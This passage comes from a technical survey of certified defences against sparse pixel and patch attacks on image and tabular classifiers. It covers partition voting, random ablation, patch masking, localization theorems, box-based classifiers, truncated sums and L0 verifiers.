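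The guarantee requires deterministic training, so that a submodel comes out exactly the same if the attacker did not change any of its columns. It also requires clean training labels, because every submodel uses all of them and one false label could affect every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a variant that gives each label to only one submodel, so that a false label counts as one change, like a changed coordinate, but each submodel then learns from far fewer labels. The guarantee does not cover adding or deleting whole training records, since that alters every column at once.

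### Choosing the groups

Each wrong vote cancels a right one, so every group needs enough information to classify the input. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row and give each submodel every T-th pixel. This strided pattern spreads each group over the whole picture. They also tried random groups, and overlapping groups in which each pixel reaches 40 of 1,000 submodels. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each submodel sees about 41 pixels:

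| Groups | r = 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 25 submodels | 72.1% | 60.8% | 42.5% | 14.2% |
| Overlapping, 1,000 submodels | 73.7% | 64.3% | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Strided, 25 submodels | 76.1% | 67.6% | 53.0% | 25.0% |

Square tiles did much worse than random groups. Neighbouring pixels carry largely the same information, and a tile at the edge may miss the object. The strided pattern can also fail, because on an image 32 pixels wide, 32 submodels would each see a single column of pixels. For tabular data, whose columns have no natural order, regular spacing brought no consistent benefit, so Hammoudeh and Lowd used random groups.

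### A second round of voting

Ordinary voting doesn't use the scores that submodels voting for losing classes give to the two leading classes. Rezaei and colleagues devised a run-off for defences against poisoning, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted it. The two classes with the most votes enter a second round, in which each submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

An attacker can defeat the winner A in two ways. One is to get some class into the second round and have it beat A there. The other is to push A out of the top two, which means that two classes must overtake it. Moving a vote from A to B cuts A's lead over B by two and its lead over C by one. If those leads are a and b, the number of changes that A can absorb follows the recursion

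$$D(a,b)=1+\min\{D(a-2,b-1),\,D(a-1,b-2)\},$$

which stops when one more change could put A behind both. The certified radius is the smaller of the limits for the two routes.

In the example with votes of 18, 5 and 2, suppose every submodel that did not vote for A ranks it second. A then beats B by 20 to 5 in the run-off, so it still wins after seven changes. Getting C into the run-off and past A would take more changes, and pushing A out of the top two would take 11. The run-off raises the radius from six to seven without retraining. In the settings tested, it raised certified accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on MNIST.

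### Results

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with random ablation, using the tighter estimates of Jia and colleagues, on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. The tabular tasks are to predict a temperature to within 3°C from the 128 columns of Weather, and a house price to within 15% from the 352 columns of Ames. For the tabular tasks, the prediction is the median of the submodels' outputs, which stays below the upper limit as long as more than half of the outputs do. The lower limit works the same way, so each limit can be treated as a two-class vote with its own radius, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two.

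| Data | Median radius, partition | Median radius, ablation | Accuracy, partition | Accuracy, ablation | Accuracy of one undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 10 pixels | 62.4% | 64.7% | 95.4% |
| MNIST | 12 pixels | 10 pixels | 87.2% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Weather | 4 columns | 1 column | 76.1% | 75.2% | 92.6% |
| Ames | 3 columns | 1 column | 65.5% | 67.2% | 88.1% |

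Each method uses the setting that gives its largest median radius. With fewer submodels, the partition can match ablation's radius at higher accuracy: 75.0% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on MNIST, 85.3% on Weather and 84.6% on Ames.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds with fixed groups and 5.4 seconds with ablation. The speed-up ranged from 235 times on MNIST to about 3,100 times on Weather. Training was slower on CIFAR-10, where the 115 submodels needed 17 hours on one graphics card, ten times as long as the single ablation network, although they could train in parallel. It was faster on Weather, where the 31 submodels trained in under five minutes and the ablation model took 87 minutes. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test ImageNet, where training many networks would take a lot of computation.

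The number of submodels sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10 with the run-off:

| Submodels | Pixels seen by each | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 8 | 12 |
| 55 | 19 | 70.3% | 11 | 27 |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 13 | 57 |
| 225 | 5 | 56.6% | 8 | 112 |

In the extreme case of 1,024 submodels that each see a single pixel, the ensemble classified 35.5% of images correctly and certified 23.2% against 52 changed pixels. Always guessing the same class would give 10% at any radius. On Ames, always guessing the median price is right for 31.4% of houses, whatever the attacker does. The best partition certified 50.2% of houses at three changed columns but only 31.7% at eight, barely above the constant guess.

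### Where does the advantage come from?

Partitioning gives larger radii even though its bound is no better than random ablation's. If each of T submodels receives k = d/T of the d coordinates, r changes can affect a share r/T = rk/d of the votes. Random ablation's share is slightly smaller at the same k, because one draw can retain several changed coordinates and still count as only one lost vote. With nine visible pixels on CIFAR-10, 13 changes can affect 11.4% of a partition's votes and 10.9% of ablation's. With 50 changes, the shares are 43.9% and 36.4%.

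Sampling error also explains little. With 100,000 copies and the confidence level used in this comparison, each leading class's estimated vote share is off by at most about 0.7 percentage points. When ablation keeps ten pixels, each further changed pixel reduces the lead by about two points, so exact vote shares would add at most one pixel to the radius.

The results at nearly equal visibility point to the run-off as the main reason on images. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

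| Method | Visible pixels | r = 0 | 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | 10 | 61.7% | 47.5% | 34.4% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Partition, ordinary vote | about 9 | 62.4% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 19.7% | 7.0% |
| Partition, run-off | about 9 | 62.4% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 22.6% | 8.2% |

With ordinary voting, the partition is no better than ablation at 13 pixels and worse beyond that. On MNIST, its best median radius without the run-off is 9, compared with 10 for ablation. A run-off doesn't require fixed groups, so ablation might benefit from one too, though it would have to estimate more quantities by sampling.

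The partition is noticeably more accurate than ablation when its submodels see more pixels. With about 25 visible pixels and ordinary voting, it classified 74.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 68.1% for ablation, and both had a median radius of 9. The strided groups probably account for much of this difference. Specialised submodels may also help, but the two methods used different networks as well, so the comparison cannot separate these causes. Training one shared network on the same fixed groups would be a cleaner test, but Hammoudeh and Lowd do not report one.

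The results on tabular data are more informative about specialisation. Ablation cannot readily use decision trees, which often do best on such data, so it used linear models. When the partition used linear models too, its median radius fell from 4 to 3 on Weather and from 3 to 2 on Ames, still above ablation's 1 on both. On Weather, 11 linear submodels with about 12 random columns each were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for ablation with 12 visible columns. Neither trees nor well-chosen groups can explain that gap. A likely reason is that a single linear model must give a column the same weight whichever others are hidden, while a specialised one can fit its weights to the columns it always has.

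### Patches: when the changed pixels are neighbours

In a patch attack, a 32 × 32 patch can occupy only 37,249 positions in a 224 × 224 image, so a defender can enumerate a fixed set of partial images and still account for every attack.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* has the network classify one block or vertical band of the image at a time, then predicts the class with the most votes. If the image is h × w pixels, the visible block s × s and the patch m × m, then the patch overlaps at most (m + s − 1)² of the hw possible blocks. For bands of width s, it overlaps at most m + s − 1 of w. The patch cannot change the prediction if the top class leads every other class by more than twice the number of votes the patch can affect.

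On a CIFAR-10 image with bands four pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch touches 8 of the 32 bands, or 25%. Each band shows 128 pixels. If random ablation kept 128 scattered pixels, 97% of its draws would include part of the patch. The band method certified 57.6% of images against such patches, with 83.8% accuracy. In a separate comparison on validation images, running all 32 bands certified 57.4%, while sampling bands at random certified 50.4%. Many bands of an MNIST digit are entirely black, so letting the network abstain on uninformative bands, or vote for several classes, raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%.

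Bands work only when the changed pixels touch few of them. A vertical line of 24 pixels touches four of the 32 bands, but a horizontal one touches 27. Even five changed pixels in well-separated columns touch 20 bands, which is more than half the votes. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, the band method's certified accuracy for 24-pixel rectangles ranged from 72.7% down to zero, depending on the rectangle's shape. Their own partition certified 41.6% for any 24 pixels, however they were arranged.

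### Hiding the patch

The strongest recent results come from masking the patch and classifying the rest of the image. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The defence classifies the image under each mask and accepts a unanimous answer. If the answers differ, it takes a mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds each possible second mask in turn. If that mask's answer stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it.

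The certificate requires the network to give the correct class A on the clean image under every pair of masks. After an attack, the network still gives A under the mask that hides the patch, and under every pair that includes that mask, because it cannot see the patch. The second round rejects any wrong answer because one of the second masks hides the patch, and the network then gives A.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet and certifies 62.1% of photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, or about 1,000 pixels. Random ablation with 1,000 visible pixels can never certify more than 34 pixels. For 32 × 32 patches, which are about the same size, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified 53.4% of photographs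 with 81.4% accuracy. Three methods that vote over partial images certified 38% to 41%, with accuracies of 69% to 71%.

Masking depends on a network that can classify images with missing regions. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images for one network and 4.8% for another. Training on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unattacked signs by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each image took 666 runs of the network, one for each choice of one or two masks from a set of 36.

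In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid PatchCleanser's second round by placing the masks so that exactly k of them hide any given patch. If the predictions differ and one class appears exactly k times, that class wins; otherwise the most frequent class wins. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. But this rule can fail even if the classifier is correct under every mask on the clean image. Suppose the correct class is A, so the k masks that hide the patch give A. If one more mask also gives A and all the others give B, then A appears k + 1 times and B can win as the most frequent class. PatchCleanser's second round is meant to catch such cases.

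A defender in deployment also doesn't know whether an incoming image is clean. PatchCleanser's check can never certify an image on which a patch has changed the network's answer, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer and the masked predictions then disagree. Zhou and colleagues solve this by testing up to four masks at once. On ImageNet photographs that a 16 × 16 patch had caused the network to misclassify, their method recovered and certified the correct class in 35.1% of cases. Its certified accuracy on clean photographs is lower than PatchCURE's, at 57.8% compared with 63.5%. Feature partition aggregation needs no such extension, because a large enough certified radius at the altered input also covers the original.

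Certifying against several patches at once is much harder. For two patches, the classifier must answer correctly under every set of four masks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, neither PatchCURE nor the best voting method could certify a single 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels. Scattered pixels are the extreme case, since each one is a separate patch. Five such pixels would require checking sets of ten masks, and there are 254 million ways to choose ten masks from 36.

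## Which data allow robustness to sparse changes, and can a classifier exploit that?

The proofs behind ablation and partitioning rely on counting votes and use no property of the data. Pal and colleagues instead ask which data allow any classifier to withstand r changed coordinates. They conclude that the classes must occupy small regions of the input space that lie far apart, and they build a classifier from boxes that cover such regions. Older work studies noisy data whose classes overlap, using classifiers that remove extreme values before adding up the evidence.

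### When robustness is impossible

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples if the data are spread widely enough. They measure spread by density. Data spread evenly over [0, 1]^d have density 1 everywhere, while a class squeezed into a smaller region has a higher density there. Suppose a class has density at most U, and the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the input space. In the sparse version of the result, a random input from the class is either misclassified or open to an attack on r coordinates with probability at least

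$$1-2U\,e^{-r^2/d}.$$

The sparse version follows from an inequality that Michel Talagrand published in 1995. Let dist(x, B) be the smallest number of coordinates of x that have to change for x to land in a set B. If Vol is the share of the input space that a set fills, then

$$\mathrm{Vol}\{x:\mathrm{dist}(x,B)\ge r\}\le\frac{e^{-r^2/d}}{\mathrm{Vol}(B)}.$$

In many dimensions, most points therefore lie close to any large set. For example, let B be the set of 784-pixel images in which at least half the pixels are brighter than mid-grey. A random image has 392 bright pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so only about one image in 40 needs 28 or more changes to reach B. (The inequality only bounds this fraction at 72%, so it is loose here.) For the impossibility result, B is the set of inputs the classifier assigns to other classes. It fills at least half the space, so few points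 are far from it, and a class with low density cannot fit its inputs into that small region.

The result is weak at small budgets. For evenly spread data with d = 784, the guaranteed share of vulnerable inputs is zero up to 23 changed pixels, 26% at 28 and 92% at 50. The guarantee also disappears quickly as the data become less spread out. If every pixel of a class stays in the darker half of its range, U can be as low as 2^784, and the guaranteed share is zero for budgets below 654 pixels.

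Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the data distribution, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection to arguments based on volume. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs a network assigns to that class, and they could all lie far from the decision boundary.

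### Localization

Pal and colleagues turn this gap into a condition on the data. They call a class localized if nearly all of its probability (at least 1 − η) lies in a set S of small volume (at most Ce^(−s)). A larger s means stronger localization. A class spread evenly over [0, 0.5]^784 fills a volume of only 10^(−236), so it is strongly localized.

Their first theorem makes localization necessary for sparse robustness. If a classifier has an error rate of at most η when an attacker may change r coordinates of every input, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − η in a set of volume at most

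$$C\,e^{-r^2/d},\qquad C=\frac{1}{1-V},$$

where V is the share of the input space that the classifier assigns to that class. The proof has three steps:

1. The error rate under attack is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a rate of at most η.
2. Let B be everything that the classifier assigns to other classes. An attack on an input of this class succeeds exactly when the input lies within r changes of B. The safe inputs, S, are all the others, and they include a share of at least 1 − η of the class.
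3. B has volume 1 − V, so Talagrand's inequality limits the volume of S to Ce^(−r²/d).

If the K classes are equally common, the same argument applies to each class, with Kη in place of η. Pal and colleagues point out that people still recognize ImageNet photographs after a few pixels change, so the theorem implies that ImageNet is localized, although nobody knows how strongly.

At the budgets current methods certify, however, the theorem's bound is nearly vacuous. For d = 784, the exponential factor is 0.92 at r = 8, 0.81 at r = 13 and 0.37 at r = 28, and the constant C, which is at least 1, weakens the bound further. The safe inputs of a class lie inside the region the classifier assigns to it, so their volume is at most V even without the theorem. The bound improves on V only if e^(−r²/d) is below V(1 − V), which is at most 1/4, so r must be at least 33 pixels.

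Real images satisfy the condition by a very large margin. A class whose images all have the same 100 pixels below 0.1 fits into a volume of 10^(−100). But localization does not make a class robust. Suppose all 784 pixels are below 0.1 in the images of one class, and the images of a second class are the same except that their first pixel is above 0.9. Each class has a volume of at most 10^(−784), yet an attacker can turn an image of one class into an image of the other by changing a single pixel.

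### Separation

The second theorem therefore requires distance between the classes. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a fraction η of its inputs, and at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2r coordinate changes of any other class's set. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most η + γ against an attacker who changes r coordinates.

The classifier assigns class k to every input that is within r changes of S_k and of no other set. If an input in S_k is more than 2r changes from every other set, then after an attack on r coordinates it is still within r changes of S_k and more than r changes from the others, so the classifier still outputs k. Only the shares η and γ can cause errors. The argument works for any distance, and it covers the L2 result that Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023).

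The proof does not use the volume of the sets. Separation alone nearly determines whether a robust classifier exists, because it is also necessary. Two inputs from different classes can both be robust to r changes only if they differ in at least 2r + 1 coordinates. If they differ in at most 2r, copying half of the differing values from one to the other gives an input within r changes of both. A classifier gives that input only one label, so at least one of the two original inputs is not robust.

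Most pairs of photographs differ in nearly every pixel, including two photographs of the same cat in slightly different light. The separation condition is hard to use because the sets S_k must also contain nearly all future images of their class, and the theorem doesn't show how to find such sets.

### A classifier made of boxes

Even with the sets in hand, counting the changes needed to reach a set of complicated shape is computationally hard. Pal and colleagues replace the sets with boxes. A box gives each coordinate i a range from a_i to b_i, and the distance from an input to the box is the number of coordinates outside their range:

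$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{box})=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf 1[x_i\notin[a_i,b_i]].$$

Each such coordinate has to change, and moving it to the nearest end of its range is enough. Each box has a class label, and a class can have many boxes. The classifier, Box-NN, returns the label of the nearest box.

Let D_A be the distance to the nearest box of the predicted class and D_B the distance to the nearest box of any other class. One changed coordinate can raise D_A by at most one and lower D_B by at most one, which shrinks the margin D_B − D_A by at most two. The answer therefore stays the same for every attack with

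$$r<\frac{D_B-D_A}{2}.$$

The certificate is deterministic and takes one pass over the boxes to compute. Ablation's best MNIST setting cannot certify more than 11 pixels. Box-NN has no such low built-in limit, and a margin of 784, for example, would certify 391 pixels.

For an example with three coordinates, let the cat box allow values from 0 to 0.3 in each coordinate and the dog box values from 0.7 to 1:

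| Input | Distance to cat box | Distance to dog box | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.25) | 0 | 3 | cat |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.25) | 1 | 2 | cat |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.25) | 2 | 1 | dog |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) | 1 | 3 | cat |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | tie |

The first input has a margin of 3, which certifies it against one change, and a second change flips the answer. The fourth input has a margin of 2, which certifies it against no changes, because a single change can produce a tie.

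### Training the boxes

The ideal objective would be the average certified radius over correctly classified training images. A count of coordinates has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Pal and colleagues train on a smoother substitute. A coordinate outside its range contributes the distance to the nearest end of that range instead of 1. For the nearest box, they replace the minimum of the distances c_1, …, c_M with a weighted average:

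$$\frac{\sum_m c_m e^{-\tau c_m}}{\sum_m e^{-\tau c_m}}.$$

At τ = 0 this is the plain average, and it approaches the minimum as τ grows. Using the exact minimum would make learning extremely slow, because each training step would adjust only the few nearest boxes. Misclassified images count with a negative sign, and the margin is capped at 50 so that a few boxes with very large distances do not dominate. Training begins with boxes that are centred on randomly chosen training images and extend 0.1 to either side in every pixel.

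### Results on digits and clothing

Pal and colleagues tested Box-NN on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same 28 × 28 format. They compared it with the best setting of each earlier method:

| Images | Method | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Box-NN | 13 |
| MNIST | Random ablation (Levine and Feizi) | 8 |
| MNIST | Random ablation, tighter estimates (Jia and colleagues) | 10 |
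| MNIST | Partition, ordinary vote (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | 9 |
| MNIST | Partition, run-off (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Box-NN | 22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random ablation (Levine and Feizi) | 16 |

The Box-NN figures may be one pixel too high. The theorem requires r to be strictly less than half the margin, but the paper's formula for certified accuracy also counts images for which r equals half the margin. An image with a margin of 26 counts as certified for 13 pixels, although the theorem covers only 12. If the reported medians follow that formula, the correct values are 12 or 13 for MNIST and 21 or 22 for Fashion-MNIST. If the MNIST median is 12, Box-NN would only tie with the run-off partition. A fixed rule for ties, like the one in Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificate, would extend the guarantee by one pixel for some images.

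The lead on Fashion-MNIST remains after this correction, but the comparison there is only with the oldest certificate. On MNIST, tighter estimates raised random ablation's certified robustness by two pixels.

Box-NN certifies large radii, but at small budgets its certified accuracy is lower than that of the other methods with suitable settings. The median does not reflect this difference. Another method would be better for a user who expects attacks on two or three pixels. Pal and colleagues did no special tuning, so some of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable.

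Pal and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that axis-aligned boxes are hard to learn, especially on more complicated datasets. The shape of the boxes probably contributes. A box restricts each pixel separately, so it cannot require two neighbouring pixels to have similar brightness without also restricting what that brightness is. An object that moves a few pixels may also need a new box. Both problems are mild on MNIST, where images are mostly black with the digit centred, but an animal in a photograph can appear anywhere and in any light. Pal and colleagues hope that accepting a slower distance computation will allow richer decision boundaries that a classifier can learn efficiently.

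### Overlapping classes and truncated sums

*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies data with no separated regions. Classes +1 and −1 are equally common. Coordinate i has mean μ_i in class +1 and −μ_i in class −1, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_i, and its values are unbounded. The ratio ν_i = μ_i/σ_i measures how informative the coordinate is. The squares of these ratios sum to 1, so with independent noise the best classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time even without an attack.

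That classifier is linear. It weights each coordinate by w_i and returns the sign of the sum. An attacker who can set one coordinate to an extreme value controls the sign, so a single change defeats the classifier on every input.

The truncated inner product removes such extremes by sorting the d products w_i x_i, discarding the r largest and the r smallest, and adding up the rest. For example, the seven products 0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 sum to 1.4, and with r = 1 their truncated sum is 1.1. If an attacker changes the first product to −1,000, the ordinary sum falls to −998.8. The truncated sum falls only to 0.8, because it discards the −1,000 along with the 0.4.

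Delgosha and colleagues prove that the truncated sum after an attack on r coordinates differs from the original untruncated sum by at most 8r times the largest absolute value among the products. The worst case can also be computed exactly. To minimize the sum, the attacker makes the r largest products extremely negative. Truncation then discards those products and the r largest of the rest, leaving the sum of the d − 2r smallest original products. A positive answer is certified exactly when that sum is positive. In the example, the five smallest products add up to 0.7, so changing any one coordinate cannot change the answer. This certificate requires no sampling and no limit on the values.

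### How close to optimal is truncation?

Delgosha and colleagues answer this for independent noise, in the limit as the number of coordinates d tends to infinity. If all coordinates are equally informative, the achievable error changes sharply when the attacker's budget is near √d, up to logarithmic factors. Truncation keeps the error at 15.9%, the same as without an attacker, when the budget is well below this threshold, but no classifier does better than guessing when it is well above.

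The second half of the result comes from an attack that gives each coordinate the same distribution in both classes, so that it carries no information about the class. For an input of class +1 with positive means, the attacker leaves every negative value alone. The attacker keeps a positive value with a probability equal to the ratio of its density under class −1 to its density under class +1, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. For class −1 the attacker does the reverse. With 784 equally informative coordinates, the attack changes each one with a probability of about 2.8%, or 22 coordinates on average and rarely more than 35. No classifier can therefore do noticeably better than random guessing against an attacker who can change 35 coordinates.

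If some coordinates are much more informative than others, ignoring the most informative ones can make a classifier more robust. Delgosha and colleagues call this step filtration. In one of their examples, the first coordinate has a ratio of d^(−1/3) and each of the others has a ratio of about d^(−1/2). A truncated classifier withstands roughly d^(1/3) changes if it uses the first coordinate and roughly d^(1/2) if it ignores that coordinate. With a million coordinates, that means 100 changes and 1,000 changes respectively, apart from constants and logarithms.

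In this model, robustness does not always reduce accuracy. When all coordinates are equally informative, the best classifier under attack is as accurate in the limit as the ordinary one until the budget reaches the transition. In another example, where the information is divided equally among groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more coordinates, the best possible error rises gradually as the budget grows. It is 24% against d^(1/4) changes, because the classifier must ignore half of the information to be robust.

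These results describe growth rates and can be vacuous for inputs of ordinary size. With 784 equally informative coordinates, the upper bound on the truncated classifier's error exceeds 100% for even one changed coordinate. Truncation is also not necessarily the best choice at that size. Against five changes, its exact worst-case error is about 47%, compared with about 34% for a classifier in which each coordinate votes with its sign. Each change can shift the vote total by at most two, whereas truncation at r = 5 discards ten of the largest products. For correlated noise, the upper and lower bounds do not match, and the best classifier is unknown.

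### Truncation inside a neural network

In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) replace the ordinary inner products in a network's first layer with truncated ones, which can stop an extreme value before it spreads to later layers. Choosing which coordinates to ignore takes a lot of computation, so they use adversarial training instead. They also prove that the best truncated linear classifier is still asymptotically optimal for the Gaussian mixture with independent noise.

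They trained with Sparse-RS, the random search attack, at a budget of ten pixels and 300 queries to the network. Truncation removed ten products from each end. For the convolutional network on CIFAR images, they applied it before the first layer, an extension that they describe as heuristic. The table gives robust accuracy as the attacker's number of queries grows:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Pixels changed | 300 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 |
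|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 3 | 95.5% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 8 | 85.9% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.7% | 3 | 64.5% | 52.7% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3% | 3 | 77.7% | 71.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3% | 8 | 70.7% | 61.3% | 53.1% |

Truncation barely reduces accuracy, unlike ablation and partitioning. But the robust accuracy figures for eight pixels were still falling steeply when the attack stopped, so the true values are probably much lower.

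The attacker in these tests could set pixels to values up to 100 times the normal range, which exaggerates the benefit of truncation for images because a defender can first clip every pixel back into range. When pixels stayed within the normal range, the Pointwise attack needed to change a median of 21 pixels to defeat the truncated MNIST network and 13 to defeat the ordinary one. On CIFAR, the medians were 17 and 3. Levine and Feizi's certificate for random ablation holds whatever values the attacker uses. Beliaev and colleagues state that random ablation is ineffective against the larger values, but they did not test it.

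A network built from the common ReLU function, max(0, z), can compute a truncated inner product exactly, because sorting and adding are piecewise linear, but ordinary training does not lead to such a network. Both groups therefore overstate their case for the new layer when they argue that every piecewise linear classifier, including ReLU networks, fails against sparse attacks. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies how well truncated classifiers trained on attacked examples perform on new data.

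None of the truncated networks has a certificate. The exact worst case for a single truncated sum would give guaranteed bounds for each unit in the first layer. But each bound assumes the attack that is worst for that unit, and there may be no single attack that is worst for all of them. Certifying the whole network would also require propagating these bounds through every later layer.

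## Can an ordinary network be verified against every sparse change?

Most of the certificates described so far need a classifier built for the purpose, such as one that votes over partial copies of the input. A verifier is a program that takes an already trained network and one input, and tries to prove from the weights that no change to r pixels alters the answer. The network keeps its ordinary accuracy and classifies with a single run, and only the proof needs extra computation. On greyscale images and small networks, the newest verifier often completes a proof for five pixels in a few minutes, but verifiers cannot yet handle photographs.

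### Passing bounds through the layers

A typical network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each sum. The verifier needs a lower limit on the margin, the correct class's score minus a rival's, that holds for every input the attacker can produce. If the limit is positive for every rival, the certificate holds. Bound propagation computes it layer by layer:

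1. Find a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each weighted sum in the first layer.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is already a straight line over that range. Otherwise max(0, z) lies below u(z − l)/(u − l) and above both 0 and z, and the verifier picks one of those two as the lower line.
3. Use these lines to bound each sum in the next layer by linear functions of the input pixels, and find the extreme values of those functions over the allowed inputs.
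4. Repeat until the last layer gives a lower limit on the margin.

Loose limits in one layer make the limits in the next layer looser still, because the two lines are further apart when the sum has a wider range. They are up to 1 apart for a sum between −1 and 1, and up to 10 apart for a sum between −10 and 10.

The attacker's budget matters only when the verifier computes extreme values over the allowed inputs. Most verifiers assume that each pixel varies freely within its own range. In an L0 ball, any pixel could be among those changed, so each range must include every possible pixel value. Together the ranges cover the whole input domain, so these verifiers cannot certify any useful network directly.

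### The bound for r changed pixels

A linear function is much easier to bound than a network. Let g be a linear function of the pixels with weights w_i, and let pixel i range from a_i to b_i. The largest drop in g that an attacker can cause through pixel i is

$$c_i=\max\{\,w_i(x_i-a_i),\ w_i(x_i-b_i)\,\}.$$

A positive weight makes it best to lower the pixel to a_i, and a negative weight makes it best to raise it to b_i. The drops add up, so an attacker with a budget of r does the most damage by choosing the r pixels with the largest drops:

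$$\min_{x'\in B_0^r(x)} g(x')=g(x)-\big(c_{(1)}+c_{(2)}+\dots+c_{(r)}\big),$$

where c₍₁₎ ≥ c₍₂₎ ≥ … are the drops in descending order. For a colour pixel, c_i is the sum of the drops in its three channels. The verifier never lists the possible sets of pixels, and the time it needs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

Take six pixels with values between 0 and 1, and suppose that g(x) = 3.5 and r = 2:

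| Pixel | Value | Weight | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The two largest drops add up to 3.3, so g stays at or above 0.2 and the proof succeeds. If all six pixels were free to change, the drops would add up to 5.6 and the lower limit would be −2.1, so the proof would fail. The gap between the two bounds is much larger for an MNIST digit, because the all-pixels bound subtracts 784 drops while the sparse bound subtracts only r.

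Earlier researchers derived the sparse bound for single-channel inputs between 0 and 1. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extended it to colour images and any range of values. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used bound propagation library, reported some images as verified even though they had successful attacks within the budget. Its code for L0 attacks is written for values between 0 and 1, while many networks take inputs rescaled to another range. The underlying method is sound, but its guarantees hold only if the program implements it correctly.

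### The convex hull of the L0 ball

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the linear step loses no precision on the L0 ball, even though the ball is not convex. Their theorem describes the ball's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

Measure how far each coordinate has moved as a share of the room it had in that direction:

$$s_i(x')=\begin{cases}(x'_i-x_i)/(b_i-x_i) & \text{if } x'_i>x_i\\ (x_i-x'_i)/(x_i-a_i) & \text{if } x'_i<x_i\\ 0 & \text{if } x'_i=x_i.\end{cases}$$

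A pixel's share is its change divided by the largest change possible in that direction. For a pixel at 0.8 in the range [0, 1], falling to 0.4 and rising to 0.9 both give a share of 0.5. The convex hull consists of all points in the input domain whose shares add up to at most r. It is therefore the intersection of the bounding box with a shape like an L1 ball, stretched by different amounts in each direction. For colour images, each pixel's share is the largest among its channels.

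For x = (0, 0, 0) and r = 1, the point (0.5, 0.5, 0) changes two coordinates but has a total share of 1, so it lies in the hull. The point (0.6, 0.6, 0) has a total share of 1.2, so it lies outside.

Every corner of the region where the box and the L1-like shape overlap lies in the L0 ball. To prove this, suppose a corner has a coordinate whose share is strictly between 0 and 1. If the shares total less than r, that coordinate can move slightly in either direction without leaving the region, so the point is the midpoint of two others and cannot be a corner. If the shares total r, which is a whole number, a second coordinate must also have a fractional share. Raising either share slightly and lowering the other by the same amount stays inside the region, so the point is again a midpoint. Every share at a corner is therefore 0 or 1, and at most r of them are 1. Every other point of the region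 is a weighted average of corners.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so the sum of the r largest drops is also the exact worst case over the hull. No other convex relaxation of the attack could improve this step.

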